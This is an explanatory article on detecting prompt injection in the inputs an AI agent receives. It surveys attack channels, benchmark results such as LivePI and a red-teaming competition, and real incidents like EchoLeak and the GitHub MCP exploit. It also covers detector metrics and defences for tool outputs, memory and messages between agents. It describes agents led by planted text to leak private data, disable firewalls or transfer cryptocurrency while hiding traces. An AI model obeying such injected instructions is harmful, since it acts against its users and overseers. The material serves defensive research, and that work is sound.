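# Detecting prompt injection in every input an AI agent receives

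## What is prompt injection, and which inputs can carry it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model will follow instructions that neither the developer nor the user gave. In a simple chatbot, a successful injection usually produces little more than a bad answer. An AI agent is more exposed because it is a language model with tools. It can browse the web, read a mailbox, run commands on a computer or make payments, and it chooses its next step based on what those tools return. An injected agent may forward private files to a stranger or switch off a firewall. Many developers therefore put a detector in front of the model to score each input for injection and flag any input whose score passes a threshold.

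### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces the tokens that should follow. An agent's software rebuilds this input sequence at every step. The developer's system instructions usually come first and state the agent's purpose and what it must not do. The rest of the sequence contains the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier actions, and whatever its tools have fetched, such as a web page or the text of an email.

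Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, put this in symbols. Let Cₜ be the whole context at step t, Γ the routine that turns the context into tokens, and Π the model. Then

xₜ = Γ(Cₜ) and uₜ = Π(xₜ),

where xₜ is the token sequence and uₜ is the next action, either a reply to the user or a call to a tool. After a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which becomes Cₜ₊₁. On paper Cₜ has four separate parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history and the observations from outside. An attacker can write only to the observations. But Π works on xₜ alone, and in xₜ the observations are tokens like any others.

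Most systems label the start of each part of the input with its source, and developers train models to give more weight to text from the developer and the user than to text from a tool. Trained models tend to do this but can fail, and nothing else in the model enforces the boundary between sources. For this reason, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security body OWASP, regards prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

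Older software had a related weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can limit that attack by checking the format of each field, such as requiring a date in the date field. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that no such check works reliably on natural language, which has no fixed format. An ordinary email might ask its reader to forward a document, but the same request is an attack if an agent obeys it against its user's wishes.

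### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that users could make applications built on GPT-3 abandon their assigned task or print their hidden instructions. At that stage, most attackers were people experimenting with a chatbot in their own sessions, and other users faced little risk.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker has no access to the conversation and instead plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing a retrieved page is comparable to running a stranger's code. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open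 in the user's browser, and found that instructions invisible to the human reader still affected the model. The delivery routes they listed are still relevant: web pages and social media posts, imported code, emails, images, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat. They also foresaw injections that persist in an agent's memory or spread from one email assistant to the next.

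An indirect prompt injection can succeed even if the user does nothing careless. Google notes in a post on the defences of its Workspace office software that such an attack may work without any direct input from the user. In two cases from 2025, the users typed nothing hostile.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's mail and files. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker's server when the user later asked an ordinary question. Researchers at Aim Security named the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it that May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

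Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues in a public repository, where anyone on GitHub can file an issue. One of the issues led the agent to copy details from private repositories into a public proposal for a code change. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* classes the attack as a proof of concept. The attack did not require a flaw in the connector between the agent and GitHub.

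### The input channels

An input channel is any route by which content enters the agent's context. The properties of a channel that matter most for detection are who can write to it and whether it normally contains instructions. A temperature reading should contain no commands, so any command in one is suspicious. But a detector that flags every command in a to-do list is useless, because the list consists of commands.

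| Input channel | Who can write to it | Are instructions normal there? |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user; the author of any text the user pastes; in a group chat, every member | Yes |
| Web page | The site's operator, its contributors and its commenters | Sometimes, as in tutorials, but seldom for an AI |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Yes, for the human recipient |
| File or repository | The owner, anyone with shared access and, on a public repository, anyone who files an issue | Yes: task lists, setup steps, code comments |
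| Tool output | Whoever supplied the data that the tool returns | Seldom; most outputs are records or results |
| Tool description | The developer of the tool | Yes: it explains when and how to call the tool |
| Memory | The agent and, through it, the author of anything it has read | Yes: the user's standing preferences |
| Message from another agent | That agent, and anyone who has managed to inject it | Yes: agents hand each other tasks |
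| Image | Whoever made it; for a screenshot, anyone with content on the screen | Seldom, apart from buttons, signs and photographed text |

The rows overlap. An email normally reaches an agent as the output of a mail tool, and a web page may contain an image. In the GitHub case, the injection came through tool output, because the tool worked as intended and returned what a stranger had written. Invariant Labs contrasts this with attacks in which the tool itself, including its description, is malicious. An injection lasts longer in memory than in the other channels. An article in the trade publication SC Media warns that a poisoned entry loads again in every session, long after the web page or email that caused it is gone.

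Some inputs fall between direct and indirect injection. When a user pastes text written by a third party, it arrives as part of the user's message. A group chat message may come from someone the agent's owner has never met, yet the software may present it to the model as the user's own words.

### LivePI: one agent, seven channels

Zhao and colleagues built the LivePI benchmark to compare seven channels on a running system. They installed OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, on a rented server. They gave it working test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, a web browser, a folder of invented personal data and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. The channels are group chats on the three messaging apps, email, local documents, links to code repositories, and gists, which are short public posts on GitHub.

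Each test case combines a channel, one of twelve attack techniques and one of five malicious goals: sending out wallet files, disabling the firewall, running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, or transferring cryptocurrency. Not every combination makes sense, and Zhao and colleagues ran 169 of the possible 420. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. They used a language model, GPT-5.3, to judge the record of each run, and checked sent emails, transactions and system settings where the goal left such traces. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

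| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50 cases) | Local documents (50 cases) | Repository links (4 cases) | Gists (50 cases) | All (169 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

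The way OpenClaw labels messages explains the group-chat column. Zhao and colleagues inspected its code and found that it passed every group message to the model under the label "user", the same label it used for the owner, whereas it labelled emails and files as tool results. The attackers therefore only had to post the malicious request in the group, and the agent carried it out. This is a fault in how one program labels one channel, so group chats are not necessarily this dangerous elsewhere. But a better model cannot make up for a wrong label. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the five models, 15 came through group chat and only one through email.

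Under a strict definition, the repository cases are malicious software delivered to an agent, not prompt injections, because their hostile part was program code that ran when the agent installed or imported a package. They contain no instruction for a text-only detector to find. Without the chats and the repositories, 150 cases per model remain, and the success rate falls to 18% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19% for GLM-5, 6% for Kimi K2.5 and under 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

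The differences between channels within those 150 are harder to explain. In the document tests, the user had asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker's goal was in the same file, which may be why so many attacks worked. In the gist tests, the user had also asked the agent to follow the steps in the content, a programming tutorial, but the same techniques failed completely against four of the five models. Whether instructions are normal in a channel therefore does not by itself predict whether an agent will obey an injected one, though it clearly matters for a detector. Zhao and colleagues also give no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and they selected ten of their twelve techniques from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, which probably makes the attacks stronger than a random sample would be.

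### How common injections are on the web

LivePI shows what can happen when an agent meets an injection, but not how often that would occur. The public web is the channel that outsiders can most easily survey. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand and partly in groups of similar cases. Fewer than half were real injections, and the rest came from tutorials, documentation and news articles that quote injections to discuss them. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million addresses searched.

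The site's own operator was responsible for 80.6% of these. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements were responsible for 17.6%, and only 1.8% came from comments and forum posts. Khodayari and colleagues also drew on two sources that index internet servers, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. About 70% of those were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends with the page, and many of the others used tiny or low-contrast type. Whether hidden text reaches an agent depends on the software that prepares the page for the model.

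The injections had different purposes. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to make an AI system produce garbage or otherwise malfunction. Another 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Many of the people who wrote these injections were therefore defending their own content, but their text is still prompt injection because it is meant to make an agent act on instructions that its developer and user did not give.

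Few of these injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats, and inspected all 5,200 answers. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which shows that a passage sits in a comment or a hidden element. Small models followed injections most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it.

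In April 2026, Google published its own study of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild*. Its analysts also began by searching for known phrases, then had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand. Again, most of the initial matches were harmless educational material. The rest were largely pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away and guidance for AI summaries, with a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete a visitor's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the baseline count, so the increase gives little indication of the threat's size.

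Both studies undercount injections. Searching for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss injections in other languages or disguised text. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, and a site can show one version of a page to an archive's crawler and another to an agent. The archive doesn't cover email, shared documents or workplace chat, where an attacker can choose a particular victim.

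### How vulnerable current agents remain

The injections on the open web are mostly crude. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes more determined attempts, made in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or a panel on a web page. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

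Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. The success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that called tools, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored nearly the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

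Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker has to guess both. But the percentages also make the models look safer than they are, because they count every trial attempt, including the many that participants never submitted for judging, and an attacker needs only one success. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

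Newer models may do better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The published rates date from late 2025, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Checking the inputs themselves is still useful because an agent that reads thousands of outside inputs a day is at some risk even if only half a percent of attacks succeed. Successful attacks can also leave the final answer looking normal, which makes them hard for the user to notice.

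### How to measure a detector

Detectors need different measures from attack success rates, which describe agents. To define these measures, suppose a detector gives every input a score between 0 and 1, and its developers test it on 100 injected and 1,000 harmless inputs. The developers choose a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

| Threshold | Injected inputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 1,000) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
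|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 10 | 75% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 90% | 8% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A lower threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. If a developer advertises this detector's 90% TPR but omits its 8% FPR at that threshold, readers can't tell that few people could use it.

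Many evaluations therefore compare detectors at a fixed FPR. The TPR at 1% FPR is the share of injections a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. In the example it is 75%, so the detector misses 25 of the 100 injections.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen injected input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points in the table and the two corners of the graph with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, even though the detector misses a quarter of all attacks at 1% FPR. Most of the area comes from thresholds with false-positive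 rates of 10% or more, at which nobody would run a detector, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds people use. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare injections are among the inputs, although TPR and FPR do not.

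## How does a detector check every input an agent receives?

A detector is useful only if it scores a text before the model reads it. This check belongs in the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, describes the harness as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it. The agent's inputs also pass through it, because the harness adds everything that enters the context.

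### From interception to a score

When a tool returns a result, the harness usually holds it back until the detector has scored it, and adds it to the agent's context only if it isn't flagged (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). The scan has to come first because the agent may act on the text at its next step.

While the harness holds the text, it should also record which tool, file or sender the text came from, because this is easily lost once the agent has copied or summarised the content. Some detectors take the source as part of their input. For example, sheltron-ai's *prompt-guard-68m* has special tokens for a source's role, trust level and type. An attacker could write the same tokens into an email, so the example code published with the model first replaces any that occur in the scanned text. Source labels like these can change a detector's false-positive rate considerably.

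Next, the harness must convert the content into text that the detector can score. Mail software encodes attachments, and a web page can reach an agent as HTML, as simplified text, or as the outline that browsers supply to screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes one detector trained on all three views of a page, with a separate threshold for each. Meta modified the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in its Prompt Guard 2 classifiers to resist unusual spacing and broken-up words, according to its *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* documentation. Even ordinary formatting can defeat a simple search. Liu found that searching for the exact injected string was unreliable in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, because the benchmark writes tool results as YAML, which breaks long lines in new places. The safest approach is to scan the fully formatted text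 that the model will receive, along with any decoded content.

### Windows and the maximum score

Most detectors are small models that accept only a short input. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, very roughly a page of English. Cutting a longer text off at the limit leaves the rest unscanned. Liu ran 15 detectors as their documentation prescribes, which meant truncating long inputs for all but the Prompt Guard models and sheltron-ai's. Meta instead recommends splitting a long text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

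Segments that merely adjoin can cut an injection in two, so many systems use overlapping windows. If each window holds 512 tokens and a new one starts every 256 tokens, any passage of up to 257 tokens lies wholly inside at least one window. The detector gives each window w a score f(w), and the score of the whole text x is usually the highest of these:

s(x) = max f(w), taken over all windows w in x.

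*BrowseSafe++* keeps the maximum score from any part of a page, so the result does not depend on where an injection sits. With an average, a long harmless document would dilute the score of one malicious paragraph. The image detector in *BrowseSafe++* scores a small thumbnail of each screenshot and a series of overlapping tiles, each as wide as the page and 1,536 pixels high, and also keeps the maximum.

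Each additional window also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector flags a harmless window with probability p, and the windows are independent, it flags a harmless text of n windows with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that is about 10% for ten windows and 33% for forty. Windows from the same document resemble one another, so the real increase is probably smaller, but it can still make a detector unusable. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test on email text cut to lengths between 20 and 2,000 words, with 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each length. The detector, DeFuse, scored each document by the maximum across very short windows. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9978, which means its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its false-positive rate rose with length until it flagged every harmless document of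 2,000 words, because the threshold was too low for long documents. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using whole documents of realistic length.

Longer windows would reduce the number of chances, but they put more harmless text around an injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that such text lowered the score that ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, gave to a politely worded injection, whereas meaningless padding of the same length raised it. Prompt Guard 2 scored the same injection near zero with or without the surrounding document, so no choice of window would have helped.

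Some systems don't simply use the maximum score. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) scores every token, smooths the scores, and flags a text only if it contains a long enough unbroken run of suspicious tokens, so a single stray token doesn't trigger an alarm. *AgentWatcher* (2026) selects a few windows using attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each token. It reduces computation by passing only those windows to a language model for judgement.

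The agent also has to wait for the scan. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes 92.4 milliseconds to scan a 512-token window on an A100 graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19.3. A text of 20,000 tokens needs 40 windows if they don't overlap. Scanning them one after another would take about 3.7 seconds with the larger model and 0.8 with the smaller. Hardware that can process many windows at once would reduce these times.

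### What happens after a flag

The simplest way to handle a flagged input is to withhold all of it. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Prompt Guard 2 scores each new tool response separately, with a threshold of 0.5. The harness passes on unflagged responses unchanged and replaces the full text of a flagged one with a short notice that the data was omitted because of a detected injection.

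The table gives their results for an agent based on Google's Gemma-4-12B model. In AgentDyn, a second benchmark, outside content may also contain legitimate instructions that the agent needs to follow.

| Measure | AgentDojo, no detector | AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 | AgentDyn, no detector | AgentDyn, Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 84.5% | 84.5% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
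| Tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 42.9% | 55.5% | 34.1% |
| Attack success rate | 39.5% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 37.9% |

The detector more than halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo and had almost no effect on the agent's performance when there was no attack. But under attack, the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks than it did with no detector, probably because the notice replaced the useful data along with the injection. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent could exploit this by planting an obvious injection in a document that the user needs. Dhouib and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 as a baseline for their own rival defence, though they used it in the same way as an earlier benchmark had.

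Removing only the suspect passage preserves more of the input. *PISanitizer* (2025) groups nearby suspicious tokens, deletes the highest-scoring group if its score exceeds a threshold, and repeats until it finds nothing more or has made five passes. This depends on finding where the injection starts and ends. Otherwise, the detector may leave part of the instruction in place or remove facts the user asked for without leaving a visible gap.

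The harness can also stop and ask a person. That makes sense before an irreversible step such as a payment, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. The Forum also considers reviewing every output impractical when several agents work in parallel. The remaining option is to have a slower, more accurate detector review what the first one flags. This second check can clear false alarms, but it can't catch an injection that the first detector missed. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its filter for memory entries runs in under a millisecond, while a review by the language model GPT-4o-mini takes about 1.2 seconds, so it proposes to reserve the review for borderline entries.

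### An email thread and a meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread about a budget and book a meeting with the people in it. The agent has a mail tool, a calendar tool and a memory, and one of the participants has a scheduling agent of her own. The inputs arrive roughly in this order:

| | Input | Who wrote it | When to scan it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System instructions | The agent's developer | Before release |
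| 2 | Descriptions of the mail and calendar tools | The developers of the tools | At approval and at every later change |
| 3 | Saved preferences, such as no meetings before ten | The agent, in earlier sessions | When saved and again when loaded |
| 4 | The request | The user | On arrival |
| 5 | Four emails | A colleague and two clients | When the mail tool returns them |
| 6 | A photographed agenda attached to one email | One of the clients | After text extraction, or with an image model |
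| 7 | Calendar entries for the week | The user and anyone who sent an invitation | When the calendar tool returns them |
| 8 | Suggested times | The other participant's agent | When the message arrives |
| 9 | Booking confirmation | The calendar service, which repeats the event's title and notes | When the calendar tool returns it |
| 10 | A new memory about the meeting | The agent, from what it has read | Before saving |

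A scanner that checks only the user's message would receive just the fourth item, a harmless sentence. Suppose an attacker controls one client's mailbox and has added a passage to the second email telling AI assistants to forward the whole thread to an outside address. The attack would enter with the fifth item, and the scanner would never score it.

A detector on the mail tool may catch it, but the outcome then depends largely on how the harness divides the result. If the harness treats the four emails as one block and replaces the block with a notice, the agent has nothing to summarise. If it scores each email separately, the agent loses only one message, can tell the user which one is missing, and can still book the meeting.

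The later items need scanning even though they seem to come from the user's own software. An outsider can write a calendar event's description, and AgentDojo includes attacks of this kind. The agent can also make outside text look like the user's own data. If it copies a paragraph from the email into the new event's notes, that paragraph appears as calendar data in the ninth item and may become a memory in the tenth.

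### Tool descriptions

An available tool's description is in the agent's context even if the agent never uses the tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program on someone else's server offer tools to an agent. The server's owner can change a description after the user has approved the tool, so a single scan at installation is not enough. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, describes two scanners that check descriptions for hidden instructions. MCP-Scan also pins approved tools to detect later changes, and Cisco's scanner combines fixed rules with an analysis of meaning. Pinning detects a change without judging whether the new text is an attack, so even legitimate updates need a new scan or approval.

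Descriptions are hard to check by pattern matching because even harmless ones consist of instructions to a model. The census of MCP servers in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) used regular expressions with exceptions for comments, documentation and defensive wording, since a description that warns a model not to treat data as an instruction resembles an attack. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained classifiers recognised malicious descriptions well enough to make YARA rules, a common format for malware patterns, largely obsolete.

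That conclusion seems premature, because there are few real attacks to test it on. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found six suspicious descriptions in a public registry. Four were demonstrations, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to call. Existing scanners also have a narrow scope. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems and reports that five security products each cover two to four of them, although many of the 38 are not prompt injections.

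### Memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways an agent writes to memory: it follows an explicit request to remember something, applies a standing instruction to save useful information, condenses a long conversation, or turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. In each case, there is typically no check between the agent's decision to save something and its storage. They attacked two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, through ordinary outside content, and about half of the attempts planted the intended entry.

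*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before the agent stores a memory entry, when it retrieves one, or just before an entry affects a decision. Checking before storage gives the detector the best information about the source and prevents lasting harm. Checking at retrieval lets a newer detector catch older entries and takes the current task into account. Dash and colleagues found that existing injection defences only partly cover memory attacks, because some planted entries read as plain facts. For example, a false statement about which supplier the company prefers contains no command for a detector to find.

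A detector can rely more on an input's source than on its wording. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) checks each proposed entry before it is stored, and accepts it, sends it to a person for review, or quarantines it. Its risk score adds up distrust of the source, the riskiness of the content, any lack of authorisation, the projected loss of security, and the share of the system affected. It quarantines anything from an unverified outside source, regardless of its content or risk score.

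Roy and Basu tested this on scenarios written by GPT-4, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. The best of four methods for classifying content reached 91.7% accuracy over the three decisions, and all four, including simple regular expressions, caught every outside attack. That perfect result comes from the quarantine rule, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work. The data contained 300 attacks and 300 entries from unauthenticated outsiders, with no harmless outside entries, so the test couldn't measure how often the rule would block those by mistake. In the meeting example, the rule would stop the agent from remembering a client's new telephone number if the client's address were unverified. The rule also needs a reliable record of the source, which is easily lost when an agent summarizes a conversation that mixes emails with the user's own words.

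Cryptographic signatures can protect that record, but as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, a signature proves which component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. The evidence for scanning the wording itself is also weak. The language-model review that *MEMSAD* compared with its own filter caught every planted entry, but the test entries were synthetic and full of explicit commands. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) instead uses a language model to find and remove passages that try to plant memories from a document before the assistant reads it.

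### Messages between agents

When agents work together, each message is an input to its recipient, and a sender that has obeyed an injection may pass the instruction on in its own words. *MAS-Guard* (2026) checks each agent's outgoing message before the others receive it. In one test, a compromised coding agent was instructed to put a real person's name at the top of its program and persuade the other agents to keep it there. The guard blocked every message that contained the name until a clean version came through, and the team still finished its task. In another test, the guard blocked the injected input at the start, which was safe but ended the task.

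A guard can also keep a history, as in *QuadSentinel* (2025), which intercepts every exchange and maintains a risk score for each agent that rises with each suspicious message. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for a separate monitor on the grounds that each agent has access only to its own part of the conversation and can't detect coordinated manipulation. Where scanning everything would take too many resources, *MESA* (2026) suggests first protecting the channels between agents that contribute most to the final result.

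The evidence for this channel is even thinner than for memory. Most tests use simulated teams of agents, and the tasks and attacks differ between studies, so the tests don't yield a detection rate that can be compared with those for tool outputs. Some tests also make detection easier. In one mode of *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for such tests, the monitor receives a description of the type of attack to look for, which an operator would seldom know in advance.

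### Why one rule cannot serve every channel

Meta's first detector, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), had two attack labels so that developers could check user messages, where instructions are normal, differently from outside content. "Jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override the model's instructions, and "injection" covered any out-of-place command addressed to a model. Meta advised developers to filter user messages only for jailbreaks and outside content for both.

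Prompt Guard 2 dropped the second label because, according to Meta, its aim was too broad to be useful. The detector now flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whichever channel they arrive through. This reduces false alarms, but the detector can miss attacks that make no such attempt. Dhouib and colleagues also ran it on InjecAgent, a benchmark with a basic version of each attack and an enhanced version that adds an explicit demand to ignore previous instructions. With an agent based on the Nemotron-3-Nano model, Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the basic attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%.

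A stricter rule for tool results would catch more of the basic attacks, but it would need exceptions. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. The agent has to follow this instruction to finish the job, even though it appears in a tool result. Separate rules also depend on correct labels. A detector that trusted OpenClaw's incorrect labels for group chats would have applied its most lenient rule to the most dangerous channel in the LivePI tests.

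### What separate scores leave out

The maximum rule flags a text only if at least one window's score exceeds the threshold. If an instruction appears only when several harmless-looking pieces are combined, every window can score low. Adjusting the maximum can't fix this, because no single score reflects the combined instruction. Overlapping windows help only when the pieces are close together. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes an agent that screens job applications and combines fragments scattered through a résumé.

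Inputs that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. *MemPoison* (2026) describes memory entries that are each plausible and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, and concludes that checking each entry as it is written is inadequate. *SafeFlow* (2026) finds that in teams of agents, steps that look reasonable locally can add up to an unsafe result. It proposes recording how information from untrusted sources moves through messages, tools and tasks, and judging the connected chain before the agents do anything irreversible.

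Length becomes a problem again when a detector judges everything together. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested each detector on the agent's whole history before a consequential action. The median history was about 20,000 tokens for the coding agent Claude Code and 22,000 for Codex. One detector, AgentDoG, cut the middle out of any history above 15,360 tokens by its own count, which affected 17% of the Claude Code cases and 42% of the Codex cases. Its accuracy was close to chance, probably in part because of the missing text.

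## How does pattern matching compare with a trained text classifier?

A detector turns each window of text into the score f(w). The simplest way is to check the text against a list of forbidden phrases. Developers can also compare it with stored attacks, add up weights for its words, or train a small neural network on thousands of labelled examples. All of these methods use only the text. The trained ones are much better at recognising attacks in unfamiliar wording, but they don't reliably raise fewer false alarms on harmless text.

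### Rules

A keyword rule flags any text that contains a listed word. A regular expression describes a pattern, such as "ignore" followed within four words by "instructions", so one line covers many variants. Most rule sets flag a text if any pattern matches. They return yes or no, not a score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and developers can change the balance between missed attacks and false alarms only by editing the rules.

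Rules tend to miss attacks whose wording nobody has listed, although rewording doesn't always defeat them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test of a detection engine on 50 business documents that a language model generated from templates, 30 of them with reworded injections. The engine caught 22 of the 30, all through regular expressions and one other component. A component that measured abrupt changes in writing style caught none, because the reworded injections had the same businesslike tone as the text around them.

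The engine caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six instruction overrides and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. An attack that misuses a tool usually has to mention the tool or the action, which may give a rule something to match, but six cases per type are too few to be sure.

### Similarity to stored attacks

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A developer can run a collection of known attacks through the model and store their vectors a₁ to aₙ. The score of a new text with vector v is its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

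s = max (v · aᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖aᵢ‖), taken over all stored attacks i.

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A reworded attack can score highly even if it shares no words with the original.

Harmless text can also resemble an attack. For example, a security tutorial that quotes an injection is likely to have a vector close to the injection's. A single hostile sentence in a long, otherwise harmless window may change the window's vector only slightly.

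Developers can also train a classifier on the vectors. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) includes one in its design for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. The first layer runs regular expressions on the user's message and then scores the message's vector. Messages with high scores go to a later layer for closer checks, even if no pattern matched. The training data includes reworded versions of the listed patterns, so the classifier can recognise variants that the patterns miss. The first layer doesn't scan the retrieved documents, so it covers only direct injection.

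### Word counts and logistic regression

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into numbers by counting its words and giving rare words more weight. For a term t in a text d, a common version is

xₜ = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of those that contain t. A word that occurs in every training text gets ln 1 = 0 and drops out.

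Logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight wₜ, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability:

z = b + Σ wₜxₜ and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A sum of zero gives p = 0.5. Training chooses the weights that best fit the labelled examples, so words more common in attacks generally get positive weights and words more common in harmless texts get negative ones. The terms can include pairs of words, which lets the model treat "system prompt" differently from "system". Apart from these pairs, the model ignores word order.

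A model this simple depends heavily on its training data. Ayub and Majumdar plotted embedding vectors of prompts and found no clean straight boundary between attacks and harmless text. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) asked whether the problem lay in the task or in the vectors, and trained a linear support vector machine, which also computes a weighted sum, on sequences of three to five characters. Some of these sequences survive when an attacker breaks up or disguises a word.

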